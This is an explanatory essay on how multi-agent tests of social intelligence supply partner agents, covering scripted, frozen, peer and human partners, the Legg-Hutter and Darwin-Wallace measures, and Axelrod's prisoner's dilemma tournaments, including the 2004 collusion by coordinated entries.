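# Using the agents under evaluation as the social partners in multi-agent tests

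## How the other agents in a social test can be supplied

A multi-agent test places an AI system in a situation with other agents and scores how well it does. Researchers use such tests to study bargaining, teamwork, coordination and other abilities described as social intelligence. The test's designers can write the other agents by hand, train them beforehand or recruit people to play. They can also test the systems under evaluation together, as in a chess tournament. This last option brings in varied behaviour that nobody had to design, but it makes each system's score depend on which other systems entered.

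### Agents, environments and social intelligence

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An *agent* is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. The *environment* is the world the agent acts on. At each step, it returns a new observation and a *reward*, a number for how well the agent is doing. A *policy* is the rule that sets the agent's next action, or a probability for each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. An *episode* is one run from start to finish. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward can depend on what all of them did.

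The *focal agent* is the agent the testers are scoring in a given episode. A *partner* is any other agent in the episode, including opponents, since in many games the same agent helps at one moment and competes at the next. The *substrate* is the rules and physical setting without any agents.

Psychologists have described social intelligence as, for instance, the ability "to get along with others", which gives a tester nothing to compute. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, define it instead as expected performance across a set of environments with several agents in them. For a single environment their definition comes to this:

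score(π) = Σ w(L) · R(π, L)

Here π is the focal agent's policy and L is a line-up of partners. R(π, L) is the expected average reward per step for π when its partners are those in L, and w(L) is the weight the tester gives to L. The full definition adds two more weighted sums, one over environments and one over the positions an agent can occupy in each environment (such as predator or prey).

On this account, a generous, outgoing agent that earns little has low social intelligence, and a successful swindler has a lot. Some readers will find that perverse. The advantage is that the measurement follows directly from the definition, without relying on traits that people merely associate with social skill. The drawback is that the same policy gets a different score if the weights w(L) change. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo accept this and call social intelligence a relative property. In their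 example, lions are good at predicting how zebras will move but may be less able with other animals.

### A measure with nobody else in it

It would be convenient if partners turned up by themselves, through some neutral rule for generating environments. The best-known candidate for such a rule comes from a definition of intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned the phrase into a formula:

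Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can spread weight evenly over infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the others.

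Legg and Hutter consider it a merit that an agent's score, Υ(π), does not depend on how any other agent performs. Two agents tested years apart can therefore be compared on the same scale, which a tournament does not guarantee.

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The measure is also computable only asymptotically, which makes it hard to build a working test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

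The obvious remedy, running the agent in a sample of environments, would concentrate the test on very simple ones. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) showed that roughly 16 environments, those with a complexity of four bits or less, would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, including any that might be interesting. Many of the simple environments would also fail to distinguish between agents. On many reference machines, for example, an environment that always returns the same observation and reward is highly probable.

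Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) wrote in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that, for most reference machines, the probability that other agents appear in a sampled environment is "almost 0". They compared defining intelligence with such environments to defining it for agents on Mars.

If adding one competent partner lengthens an environment's shortest description by 200 bits, about 25 characters of plain text, the environment's weight falls by a factor of 2^200, or roughly 10^60. A defender of the measure could look for a reference machine on which populated environments have short descriptions. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grant that such a machine may exist in theory, but finding it is about as hard as writing down the desired distribution of social environments directly.

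So designers have to include the partners deliberately. The 2011 paper suggested filling tests with agents that earlier tests had certified.

### Scripted, frozen, peer and human partners

A *scripted* partner is one whose social behaviour the test's designers wrote. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give an example with two of them, Good and Evil, on a nine-by-nine grid. Each repeats a fixed path, and the focal agent earns more the closer it is to Good and the farther it is from Evil. In the simplest version, Good only moves left, and a focal agent can do very well without anything one would call social ability. It wanders at random until its reward rises above 0.5, which happens only on Good's square, and then keeps moving left. If a collision knocks Good off course, the agent goes back to wandering. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe themselves describe the simulated agents as very naïve.

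With scripted partners, every focal agent meets the same rule of behaviour, this year or in ten years, and anyone can read the code to see what the test rewards. The drawback is the designer's labour, which increases quickly as the game gets richer. A script for a grid game takes an afternoon to write, but one for a negotiation in plain language takes far more work.

A *frozen* partner has a policy that is fixed before the test, usually after training, and kept the same for every focal agent. Training can produce behaviour that a designer would not have thought of. This approach requires training runs, often a new set for each substrate, and a judgement about what to train for. A partner that learned only from its own reward will make a different test from one that learned from the group's. Although the policy is fixed, the partner's actions can still depend on what the focal agent does.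 If the policy is to retaliate, the same partner will be hostile to a focal agent that attacks and peaceful towards one that doesn't.

Developers can prepare for scripted and frozen partners. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives the example of draughts programs built specifically to play against Chinook, which plays the game optimally. One way to avoid this is to generate new opponents for each test. Random players are usually too weak to be useful, so Hernández-Orallo suggests altering the parameters of old systems or generating programs in a special language for describing agents. Programs made that way would probably play badly, but the designer could compensate by giving them better sensors or extra information about the match.

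A *peer* partner is one of the agents under evaluation. The organiser has almost no work to do to make one, because the entrants' developers have already built it. Running the matches takes more resources. In a *round robin*, where every agent meets every other equally often, 20 agents need 190 pairings and 100 agents need 4,950. But the *pool*, the set of agents from which the test draws partners, gets stronger as the entrants do, and it contains behaviour that no designer would have thought to include.

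The drawback is that the test changes from one event to the next. If next year's entrants are more ruthless, an agent that hasn't changed will get a different score. Even within one event, the comparison is slightly uneven when agents don't play copies of themselves, because every entrant except the best has to face the best one. This hardly matters in a large pool, but it might in a pool of five.

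People are the slowest partners and usually the most expensive, because testers have to recruit them, often pay them, and run every episode at human speed. People also learn, get bored and differ from one another, so a tester can hold the instructions and recruitment procedure constant, but not the behaviour. However, if a test is meant to show how an agent deals with people, any other partner is a substitute. Psychologists face the same difficulty with human subjects. According to Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, most tests of human social intelligence use written questions or material such as photographs, and seldom confront a person with other people. Besides the practical difficulties of using other people, testers would have to decide which people to use and what role to give them.

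### Peer confrontation among the kinds of AI evaluation

Hernández-Orallo divides tests that judge an AI system by its behaviour into three kinds. In *human discrimination*, people assess the system, often by comparing it with a human, as in the Turing test. A *problem benchmark* is a collection of problems for the system to work through. In *peer confrontation*, systems play matches against one another, and the result is relative to the other participants. The robot football contest RoboCup, the World Computer Chess Championship and the Annual Computer Poker Competition are examples of peer confrontation.

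A test that uses peer partners is peer confrontation by definition, although "confrontation" is a misleading word when the agents are supposed to cooperate. Scripted and frozen partners make a test more like a problem benchmark, because the game and its partner together form an item that is the same for every agent tested. A test with human partners is not human discrimination as long as the score still comes from the game. Humans can be both partners and judges, as in BotPrize, where they played a first-person shooter with bots and judged which of the other players seemed human.

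Formally, a benchmark and a confrontation differ little. Hernández-Orallo writes average performance on a benchmark as Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], the expected result on each problem μ weighted by that problem's probability p(μ). The same formula describes a chess league if each opponent defines a separate problem. With n agents playing in pairs, each agent faces n − 1 problems. The number grows steeply when more agents share a game. With 20 agents and four seats, a focal agent could meet 969 different sets of partners, and an organiser who can't run them all has to choose among them.

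The choice of other agents affects how hard the test is and how well it separates the agents being evaluated. Hernández-Orallo reports an experiment with 2,000 policies in a simulated multi-agent environment, each of which met 50 different teams of competitors, for 100,000 runs in all. A second stage used the eight best agents from the first as the competition. Average reward fell, but the results covered a wider range. This suggests that a test with strong competitors can distinguish between agents that score similarly against a mixed pool. The experiment used only one environment and computer-generated policies, so the direction of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

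### How a change of partner reverses a ranking

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but two defectors each get fewer points than two cooperators.

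Two policies can be compared over ten rounds of the game. Always-defect defects in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

Against a partner that always defects, always-defect scores 1 point in each of the ten rounds, for a total of 10. Tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. Against a partner that plays tit-for-tat, always-defect scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Tit-for-tat cooperates with this partner in all ten rounds and scores 30. The table also includes always-cooperate, both as a partner and as a focal policy.

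| Partner | Focal agent: always-defect | Focal agent: tit-for-tat | Focal agent: always-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Always-cooperate | 50 | 30 | 30 |

Whether always-defect or tit-for-tat scores higher depends on which partners are in the pool and in what proportions. In a pool that contains only these two policies, with a share q of tit-for-tat, always-defect averages 10 + 4q points and tit-for-tat averages 9 + 21q, so tit-for-tat leads once q exceeds 1/17, or about 6%. In a pool with equal numbers of all three partners, always-defect leads by 24.7 to 23. Doubling the number of tit-for-tat partners in that pool puts tit-for-tat ahead by 24.75 to 22.

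Changing the mix of partners can't reverse every ranking. Always-cooperate never scores more than tit-for-tat against any of the three partners, so its average can't be higher with any mix of them. A single average doesn't show whether a different mix could reverse the ranking.

### Turning match results into ratings

With many agents and an incomplete schedule, organisers usually convert results into ratings. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the best-known system for chess. Each player has a rating R, and the gap between two ratings gives player A's expected score against player B:

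E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player 200 points ahead has an expected score of about 0.76. After the match, A's rating changes by k · (S − E(A)), where S is A's actual score and k is a constant that sets the size of the change, so an upset changes the ratings much more than an expected win does. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, stores an estimate of each player's skill and the uncertainty in that estimate. It models performance in a match as skill plus random noise, adds up the performances of teammates, and uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate and its uncertainty from the finishing order. It can therefore rate individuals in team games and in games with more than two sides. Leaderboards often show the estimate minus three times the uncertainty,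 which keeps a newcomer with two lucky wins from ranking near the top.

In their standard forms, both systems use only the order of finish, not the margin. This is harmless in chess but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where always-defect beats tit-for-tat 14 to 9 and two copies of either strategy draw. A rating based on match wins would put always-defect on top even in a pool where tit-for-tat collects far more points.

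Elo's formula also uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1,600 in one pool therefore cannot be compared with 1,600 in another unless some players link the two. An *anchor* is an agent of known, unchanging behaviour that organisers keep in the pool for this purpose. Hernández-Orallo would like competitions to retain all their past participants, but warns that if old and weak systems make up much of the pool, new entrants may specialise in beating them. Ratings alone cannot show whether an agent's rank in the pool would hold against outsiders.

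## Axelrod's tournaments, where entries played one another

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out to learn how to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma well. In this version of the game, the same two players meet many times in a row. Psychologists had run many experiments on it, but almost always with people who were new to the game. Axelrod wanted players who understood it, so he invited game theorists to submit computer programs and had the programs play one another.

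Psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists submitted fourteen programs. A program could use the whole history of a match when choosing its next move, and the payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The tournament was a round robin in which each program also played a copy of itself (its "twin") and RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each match lasted exactly 200 moves. With RANDOM included, the 15 programs made 120 pairings, and Axelrod ran the full round robin five times to get more stable scores. The program with the highest average score won.

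### Where the social behaviour came from

The substrate of this test consists of just a payoff table and a rule for when to stop. The moves of RANDOM, the only scripted partner, don't depend on what the other player does. Any social challenge a focal agent faced therefore came from its peer partners.

Entries in Axelrod's tournaments had to cope with a variety of partners. FRIEDMAN cooperated until its partner defected once, then defected for the rest of the match. JOSS played tit-for-tat, except that it defected about 10% of the time after its partner had cooperated. DOWNING estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after each of DOWNING's possible moves, then chose whatever would score highest if the estimates were right. An organiser writing partners by hand might have thought of FRIEDMAN's strategy, but probably not of all three.

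The variety of entries was limited, though, because many were attempts to improve on tit-for-tat. Most entrants had read a description of Axelrod's preliminary tournament, in which tit-for-tat came second.

### How tit-for-tat won

Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points per match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it. It can never finish a match ahead of its partner, because it defects only after its partner has defected, but it never finishes more than 5 points behind. JOSS beat it 241 to 236 in one match, after two unprovoked defections by JOSS set off retaliation that lasted to the end. Both scores are poor, since two programs that always cooperate get 600 each.

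Axelrod called a program *nice* if it was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few moves. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. A nice program got about 600 points from each of the other nice programs and from its twin. Nice programs therefore scored almost the same in eight of their 15 matches, and their order depended on the other seven. In those seven, tit-for-tat averaged about 394 points and the lowest-scoring nice program about 326.

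Two of the seven partners accounted for most of the difference. Axelrod called them kingmakers, and DOWNING was the more important. It started by assuming that its partner's moves did not depend on its own, so it defected on its first two moves. Tit-for-tat and the runner-up responded in a way that shifted DOWNING's estimates in favour of cooperation. The other nice programs failed to do this and lost points. DOWNING came tenth, but the order at the top might well have been different if it had not been entered.

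Tit-for-tat did best of the 14 programs submitted, but Axelrod found at least three others that would have won if someone had entered them. One was tit-for-two-tats, a slightly more forgiving version that defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample submission, but nobody entered it. Another was LOOK AHEAD, the winner of the preliminary tournament, whose design drew on chess programs. The third was DOWNING with more optimistic starting assumptions, which would have won by a large margin.

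### The second tournament and Axelrod's replays

Axelrod held a second tournament to find out whether the result would last, and tit-for-tat won again. This time he also invited readers of computer hobbyist magazines, and he received 62 programs, for a total of 63 with RANDOM. Axelrod (1980) points out in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the entrants knew how the first tournament had gone and could design their programs accordingly. They no longer knew how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan a defection for the final move.

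Even a larger field is only one sample of possible programs, so Axelrod worked out what would have happened in hypothetical tournaments with a different mix. This requires no new matches, because each entry's average can be recomputed from the recorded scores with some partners counted more heavily than others. Tit-for-tat remained successful in these tournaments and also did well in evolutionary experiments, in which successful programs become more common from one round to the next. These are good checks against the possibility that one kind of program was over-represented, but they can't show what would happen with behaviour that nobody submitted, such as that of the three programs missing from the first tournament.

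Axelrod also found that he could predict an entry's average score from its results against just five of the programs:

average ≈ 0.795 + 0.202·S₆ + 0.198·RST + 0.110·RUL + 0.086·TRA + 0.072·TES

Each symbol stands for the entry's points per move against one of five partners: a program known only as S₆, Revised State Transition, Ruler, Tranquilizer and Tester. An entry that cooperated throughout with all five would get 3 points per move from each, for a predicted average of about 2.80. The formula accounted for about 98% of the variation in scores, so the other 58 partners added very little to the measurement. The number of entries in a pool is therefore a poor guide to its variety. Axelrod could pick out the five only after everyone had played, so the result does not show that an organiser could have managed with just five partners.

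### Running the second tournament 25,000 times

The code for the first tournament has disappeared, but the programs from the second survive in Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them running on modern computers with almost no changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Some programs make random choices, so the results differ from run to run. Axelrod had drawn five match lengths in advance and used them for every pairing. Knight and colleagues did the same, with lengths of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves, inferring the 156 from the average Axelrod reported.

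Tit-for-tat had the highest average score, 2.878 points per move, and won about 63% of the runs. A related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen averaged 2.861 and won 31%. Axelrod ran the tournament only once, so Borufsen's program might have won with different random numbers. Danny Champion's program, which originally came second, dropped to twelfth. Knight and colleagues had corrected a bug in it, and it is unclear whether the bug affected the 1980 result.

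Next they added newcomers from a library called Axelrod-Python, which contained 209 strategies that had not been in the original tournament. They repeated these matches 250 times, which removes most of the luck. With one newcomer in the field, tit-for-tat won in 177 of the 209 possible cases, Borufsen's program in 31 and another original entry in one. No newcomer ever won, but in 32 cases adding one changed which of the original entries did. With two, three or four newcomers, tit-for-tat won between 61% and 75% of the tournaments.

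Knight and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard tit-for-tat is to dislodge while the original entries make up most of the field, which seems fair. They explain that players in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of moves, partly because many entrants had designed their programs to resemble tit-for-tat or to cooperate with it. Since tit-for-tat's first win had shaped the second tournament's field, its second win is weaker evidence than a win in an independently assembled field would have been.

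Tit-for-tat did worse in less favorable conditions. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program fell to tenth but still finished ahead of tit-for-tat. A single accidental defection can set two copies of tit-for-tat retaliating against each other. The comparison is a little unfair to the 1980 entrants, who would have written different programs had they known about the errors. In a field of 272 strategies without errors, Borufsen's program placed 16th, the highest of the original entries.

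### Tit-for-tat in thousands of other fields

Drawing many fields at random also shows how much a result depends on the field. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, did this with 195 strategies from the same library. For each draw, they picked a random number of strategies, from 3 to 195, and a random match length of up to 200 moves. They ran four tournaments with those strategies: a standard one, one with errors, one in which each move had a fixed chance of ending the match, and one with both errors and random endings. This gave 45,686 tournaments in all.

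To compare tournaments with different numbers of entrants, they converted each finishing position to a scale from 0 (first) to 1 (last). Tit-for-tat took part in 5,114 standard tournaments, and its median position was 0.34, about a third of the way down the table. That was its best result among the four tournament types. The leading strategy in standard tournaments had a median of 0.007.

Rankings depended heavily on the type of tournament. In tournaments with random endings, always-defect had the second-best median, 0.014, and none of the top 15 strategies from standard tournaments made the top 15. This result depends partly on how Glynatsi and Knight set the chance of ending, which they drew at random between 0 and 1. In about half of these tournaments, a match therefore lasted two moves or fewer on average, which leaves little time for retaliation to matter. When they looked only at tournaments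 with a chance below 0.1, defecting strategies no longer dominated. Their error rates also went up to 1, at which point every program does the opposite of what its author intended. Restricting the errors to rates below 0.5 produced an almost entirely different list of leaders. Using thousands of fields is much better than using one, but the results still depend on how those fields are chosen.

Ten of the top 15 strategies in the standard tournaments came from earlier work by Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. They had used automated search to train strategies against more than 170 opponents from the library, and all the trained strategies then won standard tournaments against that collection, so Glynatsi and Knight expected them to do well. The library is a fixed set of partners that anyone can download,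 which means developers can prepare for it. The trained strategies' success therefore shows that they are good at playing the library, but not how they would do with other partners.

Tit-for-tat, by contrast, won both of Axelrod's tournaments without being trained on either field. I would count that in its favour, but a first place alone is at least as much evidence about the other entries as about the winner. A program that cooperates and retaliates will do well in a field full of similar programs. Glynatsi and Knight found that the best predictor of a strategy's success was how often it cooperated compared with the others in its tournament, which nobody can work out from the strategy's code alone.

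### Programs that recognised one another

To mark the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, Graham Kendall, Paul Darwen and Xin Yao organised new competitions in 2004 and 2005. Unlike Axelrod, they let each researcher enter several programs. One league used the standard rules, and another added occasional errors.

A group at the University of Southampton made full use of this. In 2004 it entered four teams of 28 programs, according to Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*. That makes 112 of the 223 entries, just over half the field. (A news report from the time, *New Tack Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma*, gives the number as 60.)

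The programs could communicate only through their moves. Each one opened with a fixed series of cooperations and defections and checked its partner's opening against two codes, one identifying the team's leader and the other its ordinary members. Two ordinary members cooperated for the rest of the match. An ordinary member that met the leader kept cooperating while the leader defected. Against outsiders, ordinary members always defected, while the leader cooperated twice and then played tit-for-tat.

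Over 200 moves, the leader collected nearly 1,000 points from each ordinary member. An outsider playing the same member got about 200 if it soon began defecting too, and less if it didn't.

Errors make recognition harder. If each move has a 10% chance of coming out wrong, two programs that each play a seven-move code will get all 14 moves right only 23% of the time (0.9^14). A three-move code raises this to 53%, but then a quarter of possible openings match one of the two codes, so the programs often mistake outsiders for teammates. The Southampton group borrowed an error-correcting code from telecommunications, which spreads four bits over seven moves so the receiver can correct any single error. With this code, recognition rose to 72%, and only one opening in eight matched by accident.

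Southampton took the top three places in the standard league. Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, give the scores. They were rivals from Graz with a leader of their own, ADEPT, and had submitted more than 10,000 helpers for another leader, of which the organisers admitted one. They estimated what 100 more helpers would have done for ADEPT:

| Program | Actual score | Estimate with 100 more helpers for ADEPT |
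|---|---|---|
| StarSN (Southampton's best) | 117,057 | 137,057 |
| GRIM | 100,611 | 120,611 |
| OmegaTitForTat | 100,604 | 120,604 |
| ADEPT | 96,291 | 196,291 |

ADEPT's play is the same in both columns.

The helpers also affected how unrelated programs ranked. GRIM, which follows the same rule as FRIEDMAN, finished 7 points ahead of OmegaTitForTat, Slany and Kienreich's forgiving version of tit-for-tat. They attribute GRIM's good result to the Southampton programs. Against a partner that will never cooperate, GRIM stops cooperating at once, while OmegaTitForTat loses points by trying to restore cooperation. However, GRIM had also played 0.92% more games, which would be enough to explain the gap.

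Rogers and colleagues measured the effect of helpers more cleanly, in simulations with 18 scripted programs and a 10% error rate. A leader that played tit-for-tat by default and had four helpers scored 2.568 points per move and came first. In the same field, ordinary tit-for-tat scored 2.103 and finished behind five of the other scripted programs.

In a comment on Bertram's blog post *Iterated PD* (2004), John Quiggin objected that Southampton had "won" only if one counts top places and ignores the team's average. This is a good objection for the standard league, where the helpers' sacrifices left many of them at the bottom of the table. It is weaker when there are errors, because in the simulations a team of three or more averaged more than any outsider scored. Its members could keep cooperating with one another when other programs began retaliating.

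The organisers limited each institution to 20 programs in 2005. More researchers then entered teams, and in the league without errors, members of different teams took three of the top four places. Other researchers proposed knockout formats that remove the lowest scorer after each round robin, so that teams' helpers would drop out early. Rogers and colleagues tested two of these formats with errors. A team of five still won 55% of the tournaments in one format and all of them in the other, because its helpers weren't the lowest scorers.

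Detecting collusion from the moves is difficult. Slany and Kienreich proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether one will exploit the other in a prearranged way. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, so it matters little in a league with time limits, where an organiser can play the match and see what happens. Interpreting the moves is the bigger problem. In a 2005 league that allowed one program per team, Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion because two low-scoring programs gave in to the winner's defections but not to those of plain tit-for-tat. But the two also gave in to OmegaTitForTat, Slany and Kienreich's own program, for which they had arranged nothing. They concluded that their suspicion was most likely mistaken.

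An organiser could instead stop scoring matches between programs from the same developer. That would remove the leader's 1,000-point matches, but rivals would still get only about 200 points from each helper they met. Counting only one program per developer as a partner would deal with both effects, but the organiser would need to know who developed each program. In 2004, Slany and Kienreich entered some of their colluding programs under the name of an invented student, Constantin Ionescu, and the organisers apparently did not notice.

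## Hernández-Orallo's proposal to fill tests with already tested agents

In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed using agents that do well at one level of a test as partners at the next. Because environments sampled by simplicity almost never contain other agents, they wanted a rule for adding some that didn't depend on a designer's taste. In an open tournament, by contrast, every submitted program, however weak or contrived, becomes part of everyone else's test.

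Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues took the idea from evolution. They argued that because human intelligence developed among other animals and people, a definition of intelligence should give more weight to environments that contain agents with social abilities. They cited research in which chimpanzees and human children did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and causality, but the children did better on social tasks.

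Their paper contains a mathematical definition, which nobody can compute, and a practical procedure for approximating it. It reports no experiments.

### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

The definition begins with a base environment μ, a substrate with places for m agents. All agents have the same possible actions and observations, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The places must also be equivalent, so that swapping two agents does not change how well each does. As a result, only an agent's behaviour can make it more successful than another.

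The places then need agents. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, shorter descriptions get higher probabilities: p(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)) for a base environment and p(π) = 2^(−K(π)) for an agent. If σ stands for a base environment together with its m agents, the start-up distribution is

p(σ) = p(μ) × p(π₁) × p(π₂) × … × p(πₘ)

A 10-bit environment with a 5-bit agent and an 8-bit agent therefore has a probability of 2^(−23), or about one in 8.4 million. Multiplying the probabilities treats the agents as independent of the environment and of one another. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true in nature, but the assumption lets a tester study agents and environments separately. Other agents are now certain to be present, because the tester chooses m, but most of them will be very simple programs, such as one that always moves left, and will offer little social interaction.

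Selection is supposed to improve them. After each step, every agent has an average reward so far, R, and it dies with probability

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

Here δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly reward affects survival. The other constant, ε, is the risk that remains even for an agent with a perfect record. It can be zero but must be less than 1 − δ.

Suppose δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. An agent averaging 0.6 dies with probability 0.2 × 0.4/2 + 0.01 = 0.05, and an agent averaging −0.2 dies with probability 0.2 × 1.2/2 + 0.01 = 0.13. If their averages stay the same, the better agent has a 60% chance of surviving the next ten steps and the other has a 25% chance.

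A new agent replaces each one that dies. At each step, there is also a constant probability c that a new base environment, drawn from p(μ), replaces the current one while the agents stay. With c = 0.01, an environment lasts 100 steps on average, so an agent that has mastered only one environment soon loses its advantage. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted agents to adapt to one another rather than to a particular environment.

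After i steps, each program π has some probability qᵢ(π) of occupying a given place. The *Darwin–Wallace distribution* of degree i, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, puts these probabilities into the start-up formula:

pᵢ(σ) = p(μ) × qᵢ(π₁) × qᵢ(π₂) × … × qᵢ(πₘ)

Degree 0 is the start-up distribution. At higher degrees, sophisticated agents should be more likely, just as a mammal is more likely on Earth today than it was in the Precambrian. A tester could define intelligence as expected performance under this distribution, with a separate definition for every choice of i and m.

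The effect of selection depends on where the new agents come from, and the 2011 paper leaves two options open. If they always come from the original p(π), selection has very little effect. With the constants above, an agent's risk of dying is always between 0.01 and 0.21, so the best agents last on average at most 21 times as long as the worst. No program can therefore become more than 21 times as common as it was at the start, and a 200-bit program, which starts with a probability of 2^(−200), remains practically absent.

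If the new agents come from the current distribution qᵢ, advantages compound from step to step, and a rare program can eventually become common. This works in theory because the distribution covers every possible program. In a simulation with a thousand places, however, a program can't spread unless it first turns up by chance. Selection can't build it from simpler programs either, because Hernández-Orallo and colleagues left out mutation, inheritance and reproduction, along with everything else in evolution that they didn't consider strictly necessary.

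They don't suggest running this process. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the computable substitutes would still take far too long, and somebody would have to choose the constants.

### Certifying agents at one level to populate the next

The practical version replaces natural selection with artificial selection, using agents that developers have already built. The organiser puts a first generation of agents of unknown ability into a multi-agent environment and runs it until each agent's average reward is stable. The organiser then keeps most of the best agents, removes most of the worst and brings in some new ones. Repeating this over many environments certifies agents at one degree of the test, and the certified agents populate the tests for the next degree.

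An agent is thus a peer partner while the organiser is measuring its level. It can serve as a frozen partner afterwards if it stops learning. Later entrants would then take the same test as earlier ones, unlike in an ordinary tournament.

The procedure also addresses a circular problem. The difficulty of a social test depends on the partners' ability, just as the difficulty of a chess game depends on the opponent, but measuring that ability takes a social test. Certification makes the measurement recursive. The partners at level 3 have scores from level 2, where they met partners with scores from level 1, and so on down to a starting level with simple programs or no partners. Nothing in the procedure relies on human language or human examiners, so it could in principle continue beyond human ability.

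Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise the worry that a highly intelligent agent might score worse at a low level than a less intelligent one, and that the organiser would then remove the more intelligent agent. They answer that selection is probabilistic and that the organiser might reintroduce the agent at a higher level, where it could eventually end up "in its right place".

This reply isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the partners at the lowest level are always-cooperate and always-defect in equal numbers, and each match lasts ten rounds. Always-defect averages 30 points a match, tit-for-tat 19.5 and always-cooperate 15. An organiser who certifies only the top scorer will fill the next level with copies of always-defect. When tit-for-tat returns, it scores 9 against them, while they score 10 against one another. If it returns alone, it fails at this level and every later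 one. If several copies returned together and made up more than 1/17 of the partners, they would outscore always-defect.

The actual proposal has some protection against this. A few copies of tit-for-tat might survive the first selection by luck, and an organiser would use many games, some of which might not reward constant defection. Neither guarantees that an able agent gets through. The organiser certifies only the ability to do well with the partners at that level, and those partners then shape the next test.

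### Six agents in nine-cell worlds

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, took a first step by adding agents to a test designed for a single agent. Humans and simple learning programs had scored similarly on an earlier version of the test. One suspected reason was that it hardly measured social intelligence, since its worlds contained no other agents worth interacting with.

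Each world had nine cells with random one-way connections that let an agent get from any cell to any other. Good and Evil, from Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's example, followed the same sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. A reward lost half its value at each step and disappeared when an agent entered the cell and collected it. Because of this symmetry between Good and Evil, an agent moving at random on its own would average a reward of zero.

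The experiment used six agents:

- The *oracle* knew which cell Good would enter next and went there if it could.
- The *trivial follower* moved to Good's cell when Good was next to it. Otherwise it moved at random while trying to avoid Evil.
- The *random agent* chose among the available moves with equal probability.
- *Q-learning*, *SARSA* and *QV-learning* are closely related reinforcement learning algorithms. They keep tables of how much reward to expect in each state, and they revise the entries as they go. Here, a state was a description of what every cell contained.

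Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tuned the three learning algorithms for playing alone, with 1,000 sessions for each setting they tried. They then ran every test in 100 worlds.

When tested alone, the oracle did very well and the follower averaged slightly above 0.5. The learning agents learned slowly, but after 10,000 steps they were getting close to the follower's average.

In the competitive test, all six agents shared a world, and agents in the same cell split its reward. The oracle and the follower scored less than before but still did well. The three learning agents fell to the level of the random agent, which scored a little below zero because the others took most of the positive rewards.

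For the cooperative test, each agent received the average of everything the group had collected. The learning agents did equally badly. In a smaller group of the three learning agents and the random agent, average results were worse than under competition, probably because an agent that receives the group average can't easily tell whether its own move was good. With only the three learning agents and 100,000 steps, cooperation gave slightly better results than competition, and SARSA gained the most.

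The last test set a team of two Q-learning agents against a team of two SARSA agents, and the teams did about equally well. Within each team, one member averaged about 0.13 and the other almost zero. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues couldn't identify the weaker member's role, and it may not have had one. They labelled the members "better" and "worse" after seeing the results, which would produce some gap by chance even between identical agents.

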